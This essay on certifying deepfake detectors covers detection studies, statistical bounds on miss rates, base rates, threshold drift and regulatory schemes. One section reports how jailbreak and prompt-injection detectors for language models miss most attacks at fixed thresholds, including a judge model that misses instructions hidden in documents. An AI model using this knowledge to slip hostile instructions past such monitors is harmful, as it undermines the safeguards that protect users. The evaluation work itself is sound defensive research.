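Researchers rarely test the free tools that an investigator is likely to try first. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) asked professional investigators with law-enforcement experience to evaluate six of these tools on authentic, altered and generated images. The investigators did not know the correct answers. Three of the tools, InVID & WeVerify, FotoForensics and Forensically, display signs of editing for an analyst to interpret. The other three, DecopyAI, FaceOnLive and Bitmind, are classifiers that give a verdict.

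The forensic tools detected most fakes but also flagged many authentic images as fake. The classifiers passed most authentic images but missed many fakes. The investigators' own judgement was substantially better than any of the tools, and they were usually right when they disagreed with a classifier.

However, Rettinger and colleagues took their images from established research collections, so the human advantage may not carry over to current generators. Ordinary viewers have found newer images harder to identify. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults recognise about 71% of pictures from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report that more than 12,500 players of an online quiz had an overall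 success rate of 62% on real and generated pictures.

Training can help people, though perhaps mostly by making them less suspicious of real pictures. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports a trial with 32 intelligence analysts in which a 30-minute course raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on real images, so the improvement on generated images must have been considerably smaller.

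A tool's published score can also leave out files that the tool rejects. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial detectors on political deepfakes and found that each had its own rules for rejecting files. BrandWell, for example, accepts only three image formats, so its score covers fewer files. Chandra and colleagues also left out any file for which a detector gave no result. Two tools with the same accuracy may therefore have been scored on different files, and neither score helps a user whose file is rejected.

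## What a certificate for a detector can state

Someone who certifies a detector has to turn test results like these into a statement that a buyer, a court or a regulator can rely on. Take a detector of cloned voices on a bank's telephone line. A certifier could make three kinds of claim about it:

- Performance on a named test set, for example that version 4.1 caught 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes in a particular collection.
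- Performance on a described population, for example that it catches about 95% of the fake calls this bank receives.
- Performance on attacks not yet seen, for example that it will catch most fakes from voice generators released next year.

A February 2026 publication on evaluating language models from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a named test set from accuracy on a population. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, describes the first, "benchmark accuracy", as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second, "generalized accuracy", as an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. NIST shows that the uncertainty of each must be calculated differently. The distinction applies equally to detectors.

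A claim about a detector's performance on a named test set requires correct labels and a record of the exact version and threshold. The claim has no margin of error if the detector always gives the same files the same scores. It is also the easiest claim to satisfy with a shortcut, since a detector that relied on silences could truthfully be certified on ASVspoof 2019.

A claim about the bank's calls requires a random sample of those calls with known labels. The bank can get such a sample for genuine calls, because nearly all callers are who they say they are. Fakes are harder to sample because the bank knows only about those it caught and those that customers reported. A fake that fooled everyone is recorded as genuine, so a miss rate calculated from the bank's records will be too low.

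Since nobody can sample next year's generators, the best available evidence is how the frozen detector performed on generators that came out after it was frozen. That record can be uneven. B-Free, for example, did very well on one recent image generator and poorly on another. Forecasting from the record also requires assuming that future generators will leave traces similar to those of past ones.

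### Ten thousand clips from ten generators

Suppose a detector catches all 10,000 fakes in a test, 1,000 from each of ten generators. If its true miss rate is p and the clips are independent random draws, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10,000 the bound is 0.03%. But clips from one generator are similar, so a detector that catches one of them will usually catch the others. For estimating what share of other generators the detector would miss, the test therefore provides only ten observations, one per generator, and n = 10 gives a bound of 26%. A detector with a perfect test result could still fail on a quarter of all generators.

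Both figures are correct. The 0.03% applies to more clips from the same ten generators, in the same proportions and made in the same way. The 26% applies to other generators from the population the ten came from. If one of the ten had defeated the detector, the upper bound for other generators would be 39%.

This is how the bound shrinks as a detector passes on more generators without a failure:

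| Generators tested, none defeating the detector | Upper bound on the share that could defeat it |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The DF26 video test had seven generators, so even a perfect result on it would have left a bound of 35%.

For the overall miss rate on a mix of generators, the right answer usually lies between the two extremes. Survey statisticians deal with this by working out an effective sample size:

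n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of clips per generator and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two clips from the same generator. With 1,000 clips per generator and ρ = 0.01, the 10,000 clips are equivalent to about 910 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.3%. With ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to 99, and the bound is about 3%. If the detector catches every clip, the outcomes don't vary, so the certifier can't estimate ρ from the test and would have to assume a value.

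NIST recommends a more flexible tool, generalized linear mixed models, and tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Applied to a detector, such a model could be

log(pᵍ / (1 − pᵍ)) = μ + uᵍ

where pᵍ is the miss rate for generator g, μ sets the typical level and uᵍ is how far this generator departs from it. The estimated spread of uᵍ indicates how much a new generator might differ. With only ten generators, though, the estimate of that spread will be rough.

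Extra clips from the same generator therefore add little. A test with 50 clips from each of 59 generators has 2,950 clips, fewer than a third as many as the test above. If the detector catches them all, the bound on the share of generators that could defeat it falls from 26% to 5%. Catching all 50 clips from one generator is enough to rule out a miss rate above about 6% for that generator.

### Why new generators are not a random sample

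All these bounds assume that the certifier drew the generators at random from the population the claim is about. A claim about next year's generators cannot meet this assumption, because the certifier cannot draw a generator that does not exist yet.

Testers usually choose generators that are popular, affordable and accessible, so their sample is far from random even among existing generators. Several versions of Stable Diffusion that share an autoencoder are also closer to one piece of evidence than to several, so a list of 59 names may contain far fewer independent generators.

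A fraudster who can try ten generators on the bank's line will keep using the one that gets through. If the detector catches everything from nine of them and misses everything from the tenth, its average miss rate across the ten is 10%, but its miss rate against this fraudster soon approaches 100%.

The 26% is calculated from ten successes on the assumption that generators are random draws, so it is not a forecast. The true share could be higher if new generators differ systematically from old ones, or lower if most of them reuse old components.

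Genuine files come in clusters too. Testing a detector on ten thousand genuine calls recorded on one brand of telephone gives little evidence about its false alarms on other brands. Similarly, in Liu's tests of prompt-injection detectors, false alarms on web pages poorly predicted false alarms on tool outputs.

### What a flag means when fakes are rare

Let π be the share of files that are fake, d the share of fakes that the detector catches and f its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

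πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 files are fake, and the detector catches 95% of fakes with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine files, so 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of fake and genuine files, 95% of its flags would be correct at the same detection and false positive rates.

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of flags to be correct at this prevalence, with detection still at 95%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent genuine files with no false alarms. A test set with 500 genuine files is too small to show this, even if the detector raises no false alarms on it.

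A certificate should state the detection rate and the false positive rate separately. A single accuracy figure depends on the proportion of AI-generated files in the test set, which probably differs from the proportion in the buyer's files.

### Thresholds on new data

Both rates also depend on the threshold, and a threshold that works on one source may not work on another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond AUROC*, using jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal activity. One of these, MTK, compares how a prompt is positioned among 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, layer by layer.

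They set each threshold so that 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, would exceed it. With those thresholds, MTK's false positive rate on harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat collection was between 11.6% and 27.2% on the four language models they tested. They estimate that chance, even with only 200 calibration prompts, would rarely push the rate above about 9%. On another set of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model had false positive rates above 5%.

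The usual remedy is to reset the threshold using data like the buyer's. With a threshold set on ToxicChat prompts, MTK's false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama-2, its average detection rate over 12 attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% rate had come with a false positive rate of 23.6%, not the advertised 5%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a given threshold. For one family of attacks, which add a string of characters to a harmful request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2. It caught 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. These attacks have very similar scores, so a small change in the threshold changes how nearly all of them are classified. On Llama-3, MTK's average AUROC over the 12 families was 0.962, but it caught only 17.4% of attacks with the threshold set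 for 1% false positives.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set detectors' thresholds for 1% false positives on standalone prompts and kept them when testing for instructions hidden in documents. A language model used as a judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents but missed 80.5% of those with instructions to change the form of the answer, such as translating or encoding it. Its AUROC on these was 0.909, so a new threshold would have helped a lot. A ProtectAI detector flagged 39.7% of harmless documents, and its AUROC was below 0.5, so changing the threshold could not have fixed it.

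A low calibration error on a certificate can also be misleading when attacks are rare. Calibration error is the average gap between a detector's predicted probabilities and the actual share of attacks. Biswas found an error of only 0.062 for Prompt Guard 2 on documents with harmful instructions, but only 60 of the 838 documents contained an attack. A detector that gave every document a probability of zero would also have had a low error, about 0.072.

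On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's error was 0.907. Biswas calls this miscalibration, but the figure also depends on how well the detector can detect attacks, since even a perfectly calibrated detector gives low probabilities to attacks it cannot tell from harmless text. Biswas also reports that the encoder-based detectors were at least 99% confident that the attacks they missed were harmless. This is largely because their thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, and an attack was missed only if it scored below the threshold.

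A certificate also has to cover the detector's reference data as well as its network, because a vendor who updates that data has made a different detector, even if the rest of the software is unchanged. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with examples resembling the character-string attacks. On Llama-3, detection of those attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

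Reference data can also introduce dataset artefacts. Three oddly formatted prompts in MTK's source of malicious examples often ranked close to the character-string attacks on Llama-2. Across 50 random draws of reference prompts, the AUROC for those attacks rose with the number of these three prompts included (rank correlation 0.83). Compared with the random alternatives, MTK's published settings also ranked first of 50 on average AUROC for three language models and second for the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about the reason, but a certifier would do well to ask for results from several draws.

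### Official schemes in December 2026

Governments have begun to test detectors or to write rules that relate to them. For a certifier worried about shortcuts, the most important requirements are testing on output from generators absent from the detector's training, a cue-only baseline such as the silence-only classifiers for ASVspoof 2019, and test data that vendors cannot see.

The UK government announced a "world-first deepfake detection evaluation framework" on 5 February 2026 in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. It said it would test tools against sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, and then set expectations for industry. Two weeks later, in *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, it listed the bodies involved, including the Home Office and the Alan Turing Institute, and promised new standards once the results were complete. Neither announcement included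 a test design, a measure of performance or a policy on test data.

A related competition, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, combines benchmark tests with a live event. For the 2024 round, organisers gave participants around two million real and synthetic files to train on, according to Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new Deepfake Detection Challenge*. One lesson from that round was that training data should reflect real use. A shared collection of that size would also be a good place to look for artefacts.

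Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer generators to mark the output and make it detectable. As the law firm Cobalt explains, this duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and, since 2 December, to systems that were already on the market. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as adequate, and companies that do not sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, according to the Commission's list.

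Signatories of the code generally have to mark sound, images and video with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to offer a tool that checks for these marks. Detectors that look for traces of generation are optional, because the drafters judged them not "mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements. The code's binding tests therefore apply to software that reads marks, and not to a company that only sells a detector trained on a benchmark such as ASVspoof or GenImage.

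For the tools it covers, the code calls for error rates on marked and other content, and for tests after compression, cropping, screenshots and deliberate attempts to remove or copy the marks. The test data should be new to the system "to the extent possible". Companies may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Involving outside experts and including output from other companies' generators are both optional.

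The code may also make the watermark shortcut more common, because developers who collect generators' output as training data will collect the watermarks with it.

NIST runs challenges in which some teams produce synthetic content and others try to detect it. NIST (2025) reported at a workshop that six teams made valid generator submissions to its 2024 text pilot and 11 entered detectors. It found that some generators could fool most detectors and that some detectors caught the output of almost all generators. For the image pilot, NIST gave generator teams descriptions of scenes to turn into pictures over several rounds.

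This format regularly tests detectors on new material, though a new submission may come from a familiar underlying model. NIST's (2026) plan for the current text challenge adds a task for people who write prompts. NIST lists detection challenges for images and audio as upcoming. In July it also launched independent evaluations of AI models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, but it is unclear whether these cover detectors.

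Identity checks have a longer history of testing. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing whether biometric systems can detect attacks such as masks and replayed video, testers report the miss rate separately for each type of attack. A certifier of deepfake detectors could likewise report a separate miss rate for each generator. The US Department of Homeland Security is extending RIVR, its programme for testing remote identity checks, to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

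| Scheme | Unseen generators | Cue-only baseline | Secret test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK evaluation framework | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| EU code | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| NIST generator and detector challenges | New submissions, perhaps from known models | No known requirement | Unclear |
| Biometric standards and RIVR | No known requirement | No known requirement | Unclear |

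### A stricter test

Researchers have already tried out most of what a stricter test would need. A certifier could combine their designs as follows:

1. Write down the claim before testing, including the target property, the kinds of file, the channel and the dates. A detector of swapped faces and a detector of fully generated video need different tests, as DF26 showed.
2. Freeze the detector, with its threshold, its preprocessing and any reference data.
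3. Collect genuine files from every source the buyer will meet. If the threshold is to be adjusted for this buyer, use some of these files for that and keep the others for measuring false positives.
4. Make fakes with generators released after the detector's training ended. Use many generators and few clips from each, match the subjects to those of the genuine files, and send both classes through the same channel.
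5. Train simple classifiers on suspect cues in the test set, such as silence, file size, compression and formatting. If one of them does much better than chance, repair the test set before going on.
6. Run the detector once, and report how many files it rejected.
7. Edit the known cues in genuine files, with a placebo edit for comparison, and count how many verdicts change.
8. Report the miss rate for each generator, including the worst, and the false positive rate for each source.

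If the vendor shares the training data, the evaluator should run the cue-only classifiers on them too. A cue inflates the score only if it is associated with the same label in the training data and the test set, so a clean test set prevents the inflation even when the training data are secret. The edits in step 7 can then show whether the detector still relies on the cue.

The bank's certificate might state that, at a threshold of 0.82, version 4.1 flagged 2 of 6,000 genuine calls, each from a different caller, in September 2026. This puts the upper bound on its false positive rate at about 0.1%. The certificate might also state that the detector caught at least 45 of 50 clips from each of 11 voice generators released between March and August 2026, but only 14 of 50 from a twelfth. If the 12 were a random sample, up to 34% of such generators could defeat the detector. Vendors would be reluctant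 to publish that last figure, but the bank needs it more than an average detection rate.

Finding enough generators would be the main difficulty. Ren and colleagues tested image detectors on 291 generators, though many probably share components. There may not be 59 independent video generators. Commercial platforms also restrict what testers can make, as the DF26 team found. Creating intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent has been illegal in the UK since February, so a realistic test for that abuse would need consenting subjects.

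Keeping a test set secret makes its artefacts harder to find. Müller and colleagues could discover the uneven silences in ASVspoof 2019 because the dataset was public. An artefact in a secret test set could go unnoticed for years and favour the same detectors each time. Certifiers could reduce this risk by publishing each test set when they retire it. They will have to retire sets fairly often anyway, because vendors learn something from every detailed result.

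### Certificates that expire

An obvious objection is that such a certificate soon goes out of date. If one important new generator comes out every month, and each has a 10% chance of defeating the detector, the chance that at least one defeats it is 27% within three months and 72% within a year. A bank that relaxed its other checks because of the certificate could be worse off than a bank without one.

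A certifier can limit the certificate to a named version of the detector, a list of generators and a date. A statement that version 4.1 caught certain clips in September 2026 stays true when a new generator appears, but it becomes less useful, and a buyer who sees only a logo on a website may not notice. An expiry date and a public list of later generators that the certifier has not tested would help.

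Another reply is to retest the detector whenever its version, its threshold or the bank's telephone codec changes. For a new generator, a small test is often enough, since 50 clips can show that a detector misses half of them. The EU code already requires its signatories to test their marking and detection tools regularly, so repeated testing is not an unreasonable demand.

The certificate's detection rate needs frequent renewal because new voice generators keep appearing. The false positive rate depends on genuine calls, which those generators do not change, so it may hold until callers' telephones, the bank's equipment or the detector's threshold changes.

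The bank can also use the detector alongside provenance records, such as signed metadata and watermarks. If 80 of the 100 fakes among the 10,000 files carry a readable mark, and the software that reads marks makes no mistakes, the detector has to find only the other 20. It catches 19 of them, so the two methods together catch 99 fakes, compared with 95 for the detector alone.

But the detector still flags 495 genuine files. Only 3.7% of its own 514 flags are now correct, down from 16%. The remaining fakes may also be harder to detect, because they come from generators that add no marks or from people who removed them. A certificate for this use should therefore be based on a test on unmarked fakes and require a much lower false positive rate.

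The result should also show which tool produced it. The EU code requires its signatories to do this where technically feasible. In this example, flags based on a watermark are always right, while 96% of flags from the detector alone are wrong.
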